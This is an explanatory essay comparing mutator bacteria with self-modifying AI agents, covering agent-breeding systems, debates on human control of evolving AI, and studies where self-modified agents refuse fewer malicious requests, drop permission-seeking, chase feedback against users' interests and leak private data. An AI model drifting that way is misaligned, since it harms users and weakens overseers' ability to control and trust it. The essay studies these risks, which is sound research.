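Two mutators with equally high mutation rates can have very different chances of spreading, because each repair defect lets through different errors. Without *mutT*, A–T pairs often change to C–G, and without *mutY*, G–C pairs often change to T–A. In *Mutational Spectrum Drives the Rise of Mutator Bacteria*, Couce, Guelfo and Blázquez (2013) tested whether this difference affects how useful the resulting mutations are.

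Researchers spread ordinary *E. coli* and two mutator strains, *mutY* and *mutT*, on plates containing an antibiotic, so that only resistant mutants could grow. They then measured the growth of 42 resistant colonies for each strain and drug. On rifampicin, resistant mutants from the *mutY* strain grew faster than those from the other two strains. On streptomycin, the *mutY* mutants grew more slowly, and the *mutT* mutants tended to do well.

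Sequencing showed why. Streptomycin resistance requires a change in a particular ribosomal protein, and some changes slow the cell down more than others. Eight of the ten *mutY* mutants that the researchers sequenced had the same change, which slows the cell considerably, while nine of the ten *mutT* mutants shared one that slows it much less. The researchers used tetracycline as a control. The bacteria already had a gene for resistance to it, but a repressor kept the gene switched off, so any mutation that broke the repressor made them resistant. With tetracycline, neither mutator differed significantly from the ordinary strain.

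They then simulated populations in which mutators were 100 times as likely as ordinary cells to acquire the only beneficial mutation available. Mutators took over in 0.6 per cent of runs when the mutation benefited both types equally, and in 12.2 per cent when it benefited mutators 1.8 times as much. Most of the increase came from runs in which ordinary cells also acquired the mutation. With equal benefits, mutators always lost those runs because of their load of harmful mutations, but a larger benefit could outweigh that load.

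The simulation covers a single step of adaptation, so its percentages won't carry over to a population that keeps finding new improvements. But the general point probably applies to AI agents. An agent that often rewrites its testing tools and one that often rewrites its permissions may make the same number of edits, but they would differ in what they gain and what they put at risk.

### Losing abilities that selection does not maintain

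In *Costs and benefits of high mutation rates*, Giraud and colleagues (2001) followed *E. coli* as it colonised the guts of mice. A high mutation rate helped the bacteria at first because it let them adapt faster, but the benefit disappeared once they had adapted. The mutators also accumulated mutations that made no difference in the gut but were often harmful in other environments.

This kind of loss is the closest parallel in these experiments to AI agents losing their values. If a company chooses which agents to copy by how fast they write code, and never checks whether they still ask for permission, an edit that stops an agent from asking doesn't make it less likely to be copied. Similarly, a mutation that ruins a bacterium's growth outside the gut doesn't harm it while it stays inside.

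Lenski's populations provide a much longer record. For decades, glucose was the only food in the flasks that the original bacteria could use, so a cell that lost the ability to live on another sugar, such as maltose, would usually have been no worse off. It might lose that ability through a mutation that improves growth on glucose but damages growth on maltose, which biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy. Or the genes for using maltose might accumulate mutations that don't affect growth on glucose, which is called mutation accumulation.

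In the AI case, antagonistic pleiotropy corresponds to a value change that itself improves performance, and mutation accumulation corresponds to value changes that spread because they occur alongside changes that improve performance. The two processes should leave different patterns in the bacteria. Trade-offs from antagonistic pleiotropy should appear early, when the bacteria are improving fastest, and should often affect every population. Damage from mutation accumulation should appear late, and mutators should have much more of it.

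Early evidence favoured trade-offs, because respiration tests on many nutrients after 20,000 generations suggested large losses that had arisen quickly and in most of the populations. But when Leiby and Marx (2014) repeated the tests in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, the bacteria also appeared to have got worse at using glucose, even though they were plainly growing faster on it. The populations seemed to have become worse at changing the colour of the dye that the test relies on. Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth directly, in well-shaken cultures like those of the original experiment.

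They used one strain from each population at 20,000 generations and another at 50,000, plus an extra strain at 50,000 from a population that had split into two types. The table counts strain-nutrient pairs by whether the strain grew faster or slower than its ancestor. The second and third rows are the published totals minus the published figures for one group.

| Strains | Faster | Slower | Share slower |
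|---|---|---|---|
| Mutators, generation 20,000 | 47 | 41 | 47% |
| Non-mutators, generation 20,000 | 118 | 58 | 33% |
| Mutators, generation 50,000 | 39 | 115 | 75% |
| Non-mutators, generation 50,000 | 80 | 52 | 39% |

After 50,000 generations on glucose, the non-mutators still grew faster than their ancestor on most of the nutrients. This is surprising because Leiby and Marx had mostly chosen nutrients on which the respiration tests had shown losses. The mutators got worse on three-quarters of the combinations of strain and nutrient. Five of the seven mutator strains declined on almost every nutrient except those that one of them was still using.

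The evidence is less extensive than the table suggests, because its 286 combinations at generation 50,000 come from only thirteen strains, and one damaged gene can slow growth on several nutrients at once. Nobody assigned the mutation rates at random, so the mutators and the other strains also differ in which populations they come from. Still, trade-offs alone seem unlikely to explain so large a difference between the two groups. They do explain some of the losses, including the ability to use ribose, which every population lost early.

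The two mutators that escaped the general decline support the same explanation. One became a mutator late, so it had less time to accumulate damage. The other lived alongside a second type of cell that often burst, and it had adapted to feed on what those cells released. It still benefited from nutrients other than glucose, so selection could remove cells that had lost the ability to use them. An AI developer who regularly tests for a behaviour, and refuses to copy agents that fail, would protect that behaviour in a similar way.

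Leiby and Marx also looked for signs of the damage itself. One mutator population had acquired 627 single-letter changes in its DNA by generation 40,000, and 513 of them altered a protein. Random changes tend to make proteins less stable, and lowering the temperature can partly compensate, so the researchers grew the strains at 30°C as well as the usual 37°C.

At generation 50,000, the mutators did better relative to their ancestor in the cooler cultures in 98 cases and worse in 37, while non-mutators did better in 56 and worse in 57. Where mutators had stopped growing on a nutrient, cooling restored growth in 35 of 61 cases, compared with 6 of 23 for non-mutators. Mutators at generation 20,000 did not show this pattern, so the repair defect itself wasn't making them sensitive to heat. Many of the lost abilities had apparently declined gradually, leaving proteins that still worked a little.

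The decline also took a long time to show. At generation 20,000, after about eight years of daily transfers, even the mutators had improved on slightly more combinations than they had declined on. Over shorter periods there may be no loss. According to *The Origins of Specialization*, the populations gained fitness in other environments more often than they lost it during their first 2,000 generations. In the study where *mutS* mutators won on lactate and glycerol, mutators did better on other nutrients after a short period of evolution. A brief experiment with self-modifying agents could likewise find no change in their values, but that would be little evidence of what many more rounds of editing would do.

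Leiby and Marx also could not predict which abilities the bacteria would lose. They expected the bacteria to lose the ability to use nutrients that they process very differently from glucose, and to keep the ability to use similar ones. They measured similarity with a computer model of *E. coli*'s metabolism, but this measure did not predict the changes in growth. The amount of DNA needed to use a nutrient did not predict the size of the losses either, although a longer stretch of DNA should collect more mutations. If an AI agent's values erode in the same way, a developer may not be able to guess which ones to watch.

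### Do useful genes decay as well?

In *Mutator genomes decay, despite sustained fitness gains, in a long-term experiment*, Couce, Caudwell and colleagues (2017) examined the genomes of the six mutator populations, whose fitness was still rising, to find out what best predicted where mutations had appeared. If selection had been removing harmful mutations, most surviving mutations should leave proteins intact. Otherwise, the pattern should depend mainly on which errors the faulty repair system fails to correct and on the neighbouring letters of DNA.

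Two *E. coli* strains that had diverged in nature for more than 20 million years served as a comparison. A mutation that left the protein unchanged was 16.6 times as likely to appear as a difference between the strains as one that altered it. A mutation's effect on the protein accounted for 87 per cent of the variation that the statistical model explained.

The other comparison came from experiments that minimise selection by repeatedly restarting each population from one or a few cells. In those bacteria, mutation biases accounted for about 98 per cent of the explained variation. In Lenski's mutator populations, which had millions of cells and rising fitness, the figure was 97.3 per cent. These percentages describe how well the model predicts the positions of mutations. They don't mean that 97 per cent of the mutations were harmless or that selection had stopped. Several dozen beneficial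 mutations had spread in Lenski's populations, but the far more numerous passenger mutations that spread with them obscured their effect on the overall pattern.

Because linkage was complete, each beneficial mutation that spread in a mutator brought many other mutations with it. Harmful mutations can also spread this way if their harm is small compared with the benefit. In *Deleterious passengers in adapting populations*, Good and Desai (2014) find in their model that the fastest-adapting populations accumulate more harmful mutations even as they become better at finding useful ones.

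Couce and colleagues tested whether the damage was confined to genes that the bacteria no longer needed. They disrupted genes one at a time and identified 544 that the bacteria needed to survive, or to grow properly, in the flasks. Within those genes, the biases of mutation still accounted for 85.6 per cent of the explained variation. The effect on proteins accounted for 13.6 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent across the whole genome, so selection was protecting these genes to some extent.

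The non-mutator populations had too few mutations for the same analysis, so the genomes alone can't show how much of this pattern is due to the high mutation rate. The comparison of growth rates is better evidence for that. The genomes do suggest that selection may protect even a useful function only weakly while larger improvements are spreading. If the same is true of AI agents, including a behaviour in the performance score might not be enough to preserve it. An agent that asked for permission slightly less often would lose a few points, but an unrelated improvement in its code could more than make up for the loss.

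## Do self-modifying AI agents meet the conditions for this kind of selection?

A habit of self-editing can hitchhike only if agents differ in how much they edit themselves and pass the difference to their copies. Copying must also keep an agent's traits together, and selection must favour good performance. Several research groups have built systems in which AI agents rewrite their own code and an outer program chooses which of them to build on, largely by test scores. These systems copy agents whole, but their designers decided how often each agent edits itself, so the populations contain little of the variation that a mutator effect needs.

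### How do the systems breed agents?

The Gödel machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003, is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python program built around a language model whose weights never change. The agent has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each round has four steps:

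1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers are more likely to become parents, but an agent's chances fall as it has more working children.
2. A language model reads the parent's test records and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

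After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real software, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The underlying models stayed the same, so the gains came from the program around them. For example, the agents had gained a more precise editing tool and now made several attempts at a task and chose the best.

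The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. If the system had kept only improvements, it would have discarded that line. The self-modifiers in the invented example also lost ground in the first round, before the improved line took over.

A high-scoring agent can also have disappointing descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore judge an agent by its clade, which means the agent and all its descendants so far. If the members of a clade have passed $S$ tests and failed $F$, the system estimates the agent's value as a parent as

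$$\frac{S}{S+F}.$$

Suppose agent A passes four tests out of ten and its two children pass seven and eight. Agent B passes six, but its children pass five and four. A's clade has passed 19 tests out of 30 and B's has passed 15, so the system favours A as a parent even though B itself passed more tests than A.

The choice of parent is still partly random. For each agent, the system draws a random number that tends to be close to the clade's pass rate, and the agent with the highest number becomes the parent. The numbers vary more for clades that have taken few tests, so an agent with a short record is still sometimes chosen. The system also decides at each step whether to create a new agent or give an existing one another test. It can therefore stop testing a child that keeps failing, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine puts each new agent through a batch of tests.

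In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the prompt that asks for an improvement, and the agents can't change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moved that prompt inside the agent. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which edits the code of both. The first meta agent's only instruction was to modify any part of the code. Its descendants could rewrite that instruction, along with their tools, their memory and how they planned edits.

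The designers kept control of which hyperagents become parents. Each agent's weight in the draw is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its test score, $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average score of the three best agents, and $n_i$ is the number of working children it already has. Its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. If the three best agents average 0.35, an agent that scores 0.40 and has no children has a weight of 0.62, and one that scores 0.20 has a weight of 0.18. Once the better agent has four children, its weight drops to 0.12 and the weaker one becomes the likelier parent. But each child enters the archive with no children of its own, so a successful lineage can keep growing while its founder is chosen less and less.

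Hyperagents also improved at tasks other than coding. Over 100 rounds, their median accuracy in predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from zero to 71 per cent. The first agent scored zero because it didn't answer in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. On a task where agents write the reward function to train a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

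### Does a tendency to self-modify pass to copies?

Copies inherit different amounts of the editing process in each system.

| System | Basis for choosing a parent | What a child inherits about editing | What the designers fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own score and its number of children | Editing tools and working methods | When agents edit, the prompt that proposes each edit, and the choice of parents |
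| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Test results for the agent's whole clade | Editing tools and working methods | When agents edit and the choice of parents |
| Hyperagents | The agent's own score and its number of children | Tools, methods and the procedure for planning edits | When agents edit, a time limit on each edit, and the choice of parents |

An agent in any of these systems edits itself only when the outer program picks it as a parent, so it can't evolve to edit itself more often. Reproduction and self-modification are also the same event, because every child is an edited version of its parent. A bacterium can divide without mutating, but these systems never make an unedited copy of an agent to compete with the edited ones.

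The simplest kind of mutator effect can't occur if every agent modifies itself, because self-modifiers already make up the whole population and their share can't change, however useful their edits are.

The size of each edit could still vary. One meta agent might habitually change a few lines while another rewrites whole files, and in principle their children would inherit the difference. Zhang and colleagues have released the logs of their hyperagent runs, including the code changes. Someone could check them to see whether parents that make large edits have children that also make large edits, and whether those lineages grow faster.

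*Hyperagents* provides better evidence that skill at self-modification can be inherited. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, grading answers to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They transferred the task agent, the meta agent, both or neither, and used the original version of any part they didn't transfer. A fixed meta agent then produced new task agents for 50 rounds. They repeated each experiment five times and measured how much the best new task agent improved on the starting one.

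| What they transferred | Median gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which had inherited a way of making improvements that worked on a task its lineage had never attempted. This shows that the skill is heritable and separable from skill at the original tasks. But the researchers had picked the agents to transfer by how much their descendants improved, giving more weight to improvements that came after fewer edits, so the result doesn't show that selection on test scores alone would have made the skill common.

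A better meta agent also differs somewhat from a stronger mutator in that it may make more useful changes without making more of them, much as the *mutY* and *mutT* bacteria got different benefits from similar mutation rates. It can also make changes in response to earlier mistakes, whereas a bacterium has no comparable way to learn from a bad mutation. One hyperagent's saved notes included a drop in paper-review accuracy from 61 to 52 per cent, an explanation that an earlier edit had over-corrected, and new criteria for rejecting papers.

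Agents that modify themselves while they work come closer to having a variable rate. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while it solves software problems. Two such agents could make very different numbers of edits on the same job. If the tendency to make many edits is stored in the files that people copy, a population of these agents would meet the first condition. But if each new job starts from the original program, the copies inherit neither the edits nor any tendency that resulted from them.

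### Do an agent's traits stay together?

A child agent in these systems starts with all of its parent's code and differs only where the parent has edited it. It therefore inherits its tools, working methods and instructions together, as an asexual bacterium inherits its genes. If an edit removed a request for permission, later generations would inherit that change along with any improvement in the same program, until another edit restored the request.

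All the agents in a run use the same frozen models, so the models' weights are outside this process, and values that depend only on the weights can't differ between lineages. People can also replace the model without losing the improvements. When Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, while the first agent solved 19 per cent with the same model. An unwanted instruction in the program could probably survive such a replacement.

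Linkage is weaker in the hyperagent system, where a meta agent can read the code of every agent in the archive and might adopt an idea from another lineage. The more improvements spread this way, the less selection favors the self-editing habit that produced them.

Unlike bacteria in a culture, accepted agents are also never removed from the archives. The first agent remains available as a parent however many better ones appear, so no later trait can reach fixation in the archive. A trait can still become common among new agents, and if a company keeps only the best agent at the end of a run, everything in that agent's program becomes fixed at once. A run of 80 rounds produces at most 80 new agents, so chance could strongly influence which traits the winner has.

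### Three ways of selecting for self-modification

Self-modification can persist in these populations without hitchhiking. The Darwin Gödel Machine admits a child to its archive only if the child can still edit code. This rule selects directly for the ability to self-modify, and it would keep every agent in the archive able to edit its own code even if no edit ever improved a score.

The test scores add to this direct selection because the tests are coding tasks. An agent that becomes better at editing other people's software probably also becomes better at editing its own. Zhang and colleagues rely on that overlap for the system to get better at improving itself. The overlap also makes hitchhiking hard to detect, since a good editor can spread by scoring well on the tests, by producing better children, or both.

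The Huxley-Gödel Machine is designed to select for improvability. It measures how successful agents' descendants are and chooses parents accordingly. If a tendency to make useful edits spread under this rule, it would have spread because the rule selects for it directly.

Wang and colleagues also measured how well an agent's own score predicts the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.285 on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot. For the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), an earlier system in which the highest-scoring agent makes the next edit (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026), it was 0.444 on the SWE-bench sample and 0.274 on Polyglot. With the clade measure, the correlation was 0.778 on the SWE-bench sample and 0.626 on Polyglot, after the researchers removed the test results that would have made the comparison circular.

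The weaker correlations are relevant to hitchhiking because they describe selection on performance alone. Squaring them shows that an agent's own score accounts for between about 8 and 20 per cent of the variation in its descendants' success. Choosing high scorers therefore favours productive lineages, but not by much. Those lineages aren't necessarily the ones that edit themselves most, since the correlations don't measure editing rates.

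Choosing parents by their descendants produced only slightly better agents. Starting from an agent that solved 40 per cent of the 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 per cent, two tasks more than the Darwin Gödel Machine at 53.3 per cent, and SICA reached 50 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours, less than half the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231. On Polyglot, the three systems started at 20.3 per cent and reached 30.5, 27.1 and 25.4 per cent respectively.

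Wang and colleagues prove that a system with perfect knowledge of each clade's prospects could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that only the final agent's test performance matters. So even though such a system looks many generations ahead, a change in values that didn't affect test performance wouldn't affect its choices.

Self-editing can spread by hitchhiking, in the strict sense, without an entry rule that protects it or a score based on descendants. Suppose a company judges agents only by how well they do their current work, and would accept one that had lost the ability to edit itself. If self-modifiers still became more common because they had found more improvements, that would be indirect selection. SICA's rule of promoting the best scorer is similar, except that its agents don't control whether they are edited.

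Hyperagents working on paper review are the clearest case of indirect selection in the three systems. The meta agent doesn't review papers, so its editing skill can't raise the score directly. A good editing procedure could spread only by hitchhiking with a better task agent that it produces, since both pass to the next generation in the same program. To show that this happened, someone would have to trace the procedure through the archive and compare the number of descendants of agents with and without it.

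### Does it matter that people do the selecting?

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS* on AI systems that can evolve. They distinguish breeder settings, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem settings, in which selection arises without human control. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital environment in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. They think the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar techniques are moving closer to an ecosystem.

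The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that the Darwin Gödel Machine is still a case of breeding. People chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He compares today's AI to domesticated animals, since companies and their customers favour obedient, helpful systems. In *The Selfish Machine*, he and Simon Friederich had accepted that AI could become a grave danger if it went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision, but denied that evolution under human control leads to selfishness by default.

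Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had already objected to the comparison with domesticated animals. Farmers breed mostly for traits that don't affect their control over the animal, such as coat colour or the taste of milk, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive ability. Selection for this ability may erode control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of their argument. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. The three had also argued that when models are openly available, many different users choose what to copy and modify, which looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that farmers and dog owners also made countless separate choices, and that this was still domestication.

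In July, after *PNAS* published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong even when people remain in control. They say that evaluation of complex systems will be "phenotypic", meaning that people will judge the systems by their outward behaviour, and that such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry concedes in *What Does AI Want?* that this is "probably true, and not without risk". He adds that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years, choosing the traits they liked without understanding the genetics.

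Hitchhiking can occur even with that concession. A breeder who selects for visible traits also copies whatever is inherited with them, and a linked trait spreads in the same way whether the favoured trait's advantage comes from a farmer's choice or from the weather. The imagined company fully controlled the reproduction of its hundred coding agents, yet the habit of self-editing still spread among them.

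The breeder and ecosystem categories in the *PNAS* paper therefore don't determine whether a mutator effect is possible. The effect also doesn't require AI to become selfish, which Boudry thinks would take thousands of generations of blind selection. A value change could be as small as asking for permission less often, and it could spread in a single round of copying.

Human control still makes a practical difference. Boudry points out that when a model appears deceptive, companies retrain it and select against the behaviour in later releases. A breeder can add a test, reject an agent or copy only part of it, whereas an ecosystem has nobody to do these things. But these measures work only on traits the breeder knows to look for.

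A thought experiment from 1986 shows how selection on one trait can change another. As *Early usage and meaning of evolvability* recounts, Braterman imagined a population of clays that vary in a property P and in Q, the accuracy with which they copy their structure. Selection acts only on P. A clay that has the right P but copies with no accuracy has offspring with the whole original range of P, and only some of them pass the next selection. Accurate copiers would presumably have more offspring that pass, so Q would rise.

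In this example, indirect selection favours less change because the population already contains the version of P that the selector wants, and most departures from it are failures. Selection might favour more change if a company kept demanding better performance than any of its agents could yet deliver. The direction depends on how many useful modifications remain to be found, so knowing that there is a breeder isn't enough to predict it.

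Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems unless someone turns it into measurements. They propose checking a system for five properties: whether it can create new instances, whether changes persist in later versions, how variation arises, what selects among the variants, and what access the system has to its environment. They also want developers to keep records of each agent's lineage. To detect a mutator effect, those records would have to include how often each agent edits itself, because a population can have all five properties even if its agents all edit themselves equally often.

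### How could researchers test the first link?

The closest evidence on the first link, between self-modification and capability gains, comes from ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. In one ablation of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the original agent made all the edits, so any later agents that were better at editing never made any. The agents improved at first, but their gains soon tapered off.

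The hyperagent version of this ablation gave a larger difference. When the original meta agent made every edit, the median score after 100 rounds was zero on paper review and 0.213 on robotics, compared with 0.710 and 0.372 for the full system. But hyperagents did not significantly outperform a Darwin Gödel Machine that scored 0.590 and 0.348 after people rewrote its prompt for the new tasks. A heritable editing procedure was therefore better than a poor fixed one, but may have had little advantage over a good one.

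These comparisons vary the quality of the editor but keep the number of rounds the same. Even in the version described as lacking self-improvement, every new agent is an edited version of an earlier one, so the comparisons can't show whether agents that edit themselves often gain more than agents that seldom do. The versions also ran separately, so self-modifying and fixed agents were never in one population where selection could favor one kind over the other.

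Another ablation shows that the gains depend on selection. Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so each new hyperagent replaced its predecessor regardless of its score. The agents could still rewrite their own editing procedure, but the median result was zero on paper review and 0.116 on robotics. Results varied widely between runs, with an interval of zero to 0.560 on paper review. Self-modification was therefore unreliable without a way to return to better versions, as one would expect if many edits do harm.

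A direct test could follow the design of the yeast competitions. Researchers would make two versions of one agent, identical except that only one can edit itself. They would mix these in set proportions, for example with self-modifiers making up 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the population. In each round, every agent would attempt the same tasks, and agents with higher scores would leave more copies. Each copy would include the agent's whole program and memory, and the total number of agents would stay constant.

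The selection rule would have to use only the score. It couldn't require agents to keep the ability to edit code, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, or give them credit for their descendants. The researchers would also have to decide how to count the computing time used for self-editing. If self-modifiers get extra time for it, part of their advantage may come from that, but if the time counts against them, the experiment includes a direct penalty for self-modification.

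One competition would provide little evidence, because a favoured type can easily lose by chance. If self-editing makes no difference, self-modifiers that start as half the population would win at least 15 of 20 competitions only about 2 per cent of the time. If they started as 10 per cent of the population, the researchers would need to compare the self-modifiers' win rate with 10 per cent.

Self-modifiers could win clearly without hitchhiking, because the ability to edit itself might help an agent directly, for instance by letting it adapt its tools to the task. To test for this, researchers could run a second set of competitions in which they installed every improvement a self-modifier found in fixed agents too, so that it was equally common in both groups. If the self-modifiers' advantage disappeared, it must have come from the improvements they had found, but if it remained, self-modification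 was helping in some other way.

If the self-modifiers began to lose in the control, the result would show how much their bad edits hurt them once their improvements were no better than their rivals'. The researchers could compare that harm with the value of the improvements to estimate how large a benefit self-modification needs to provide to spread.

Installing an improvement by itself may be difficult, because a useful edit can depend on several earlier ones. It would be simplest to copy the whole improved agent and switch off self-editing in the copy. The copy would also carry any passengers, but that wouldn't matter for the first link, which is about whether the habit of editing spreads. Finding out whether the passengers include changes in values, such as a loss of safety, requires separate measurements of the agents' behaviour.

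Each competition would take a lot of computing if it resembled a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which needed two weeks to produce 80 new agents. Researchers could begin with smaller models and shorter tasks, and record what share of edits help, do nothing or cause damage. Before running the full competition, they could use those figures to predict whether self-modifiers would spread, as Raynes and colleagues did with simulations for their yeast.

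## Do changes that raise capability also change values?

In most published comparisons, AI agents that modified themselves to work better also became more willing to do harm, refusing fewer dangerous requests and taking more unsafe actions. This gives some support to the second link, the association between self-modification and value change. But some of the agents had simply become able to finish harmful tasks that they used to fail. The shifts were also mostly in the same direction, towards doing whatever the user asks, whereas unstable values would make modified agents less alike.

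### Agents before and after they improved themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that changed by training their own weights, adding to their memory, building tools, or reorganising the steps they follow in a task. The table gives the results that have a figure from before the change. HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests, RedCode-Gen contains 160 requests for malicious code, and RiOSWorld tests agents that operate a computer.

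| What changed | System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero, four Qwen2.5 models | Safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0–70.5% | 57.0–63.5% |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, the two coding models | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | 31.3% and 32.5% | 0.6% and 5.0% |
| Weights | SEAgent, built on UI-TARS-7B | Unsafe completions on RiOSWorld | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% |
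| Workflow | AFlow, built on Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | 36.3% | 5.6% |

Absolute Zero is a training method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. After this training, all four models tested were less safe on each of three sets of harmful requests, although the training problems contained nothing openly harmful.

SEAgent, which chooses its own training tasks based on what it has recently failed at, became less safe on some tests after training and safer on others. It refused to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers before training, but went ahead afterwards. Its unsafe completions rose from 18 to 71 per cent on tests with phishing websites and fell from 44 to 12.5 per cent on tests with CAPTCHAs.

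SE-Agent spent three rounds fixing software problems and recording strategies that had worked. Its weights didn't change, but with those notes in its prompt it refused far fewer requests for malicious code. The share of requests on which it succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, and on about another quarter it neither refused nor succeeded. A test that counted only successful attacks would have missed more than half of the drop in refusals.

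In another memory experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short work histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with feedback on past actions. Given these histories, leading models such as GPT-5 acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60 per cent of cases, choosing what had earned good feedback before. One medical agent advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. No model did this sort of thing without the histories. Agents evidently copy bad lessons readily, but the researchers supplied the lessons, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would learn them unaided.

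In the tool experiments, agents built a tool for one task and then reused it on a riskier one. Across eight models, they did so unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases. The experiments had no earlier version of the agent to compare with, so this could be ordinary carelessness about security that the agents had all along.

Training can have similar side effects when people choose the data. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, and others in which training for helpfulness made a model worse at judging where private information belongs. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code and found misaligned behaviour in unrelated areas, which they called emergent misalignment. As Shao and colleagues point out, those training examples were deliberately insecure. The Absolute Zero models became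 less safe without any such examples, though the effect on general requests was much smaller.

### Does the decline build up?

A mutator effect depends on whether each further edit adds to the change in an agent's values. If it does, agents that edit themselves often will drift further than those that seldom do, just as mutators accumulate more damage than other bacteria. If most of the change comes from the first few edits, frequent and occasional self-modifiers will drift about equally far.

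Shao and colleagues found both gradual and sudden declines in safety. They ran Absolute Zero on two models for 200 training steps, testing them every ten steps, and the share of safe answers fell steadily. A customer-service agent with a growing memory was stable until round 60 of 100, when its unsafe answers jumped. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The researchers used only ten test questions at each check, so the timing of the jump is more informative than its size.

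Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a third pattern in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models a memory of harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then tested them with harmful requests. When the agents kept adding to the memory as they worked, unsafe behaviour rose sharply at first and then mostly levelled off. No model returned to its original level of safety, and safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

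With GPT-4o, retrieving more memories for each task also consistently produced more unsafe behaviour, even though each memory was harmless by itself. The design of the memory system may therefore limit the change, for example by retrieving only three notes per task even when thousands are stored.

These experiments follow one agent, or one for each model, over time, so none of them compares agents that edit themselves at different rates. They can show that more rounds bring more change, at least for self-training, but comparing rates would require agents that do the same work and differ in how often they update themselves.

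### Did self-modification cause the failures?

An agent may behave differently on two attempts at the same task, so a failure after an update isn't necessarily due to the update. Das and colleagues built SEABench to distinguish failures caused by updates from this ordinary variation. It simulates a personal assistant with access to 89 files of a fictional user's emails, appointments, finances and health records. The assistant works through ordinary tasks, gets feedback, and may rewrite one part of itself: its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switch self-modification off and test the assistant's safety on new tasks.

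In this study, a failure counts as caused by self-modification only if a paired agent that runs on the same model, but has never modified itself, behaves safely on the same test. A language model acting as judge must also find an earlier update that explains the failure and rate the connection above a set threshold.

In one case, the assistant had written itself a standing instruction to include full membership numbers in all benefits paperwork. Later, the user asked for a casual note telling a friend she might be late for dinner, and wanted it to give him "the comprehensive full-context picture", including her insurance and banking details. The modified assistant put her bank account number in the note, and the unmodified one did not. Because the user had asked for those details, the modified assistant was more obedient as well as less discreet.

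The modified agents failed 316 of 720 tests (43.9 per cent), and the unmodified agents failed none. The modified agents also completed more of the tasks, 47.2 per cent against 35.7 per cent.

The zero is largely due to the study's design, because Das and colleagues started from tests that the unmodified agent had passed and revised them to find versions that only the modified agent would fail. Their count of failures across every version the search produced is a fairer comparison. The modified agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent), and the unmodified agents failed 833 (24 per cent). Only the modified agent failed on 514 versions, and only the unmodified agent failed on 242.

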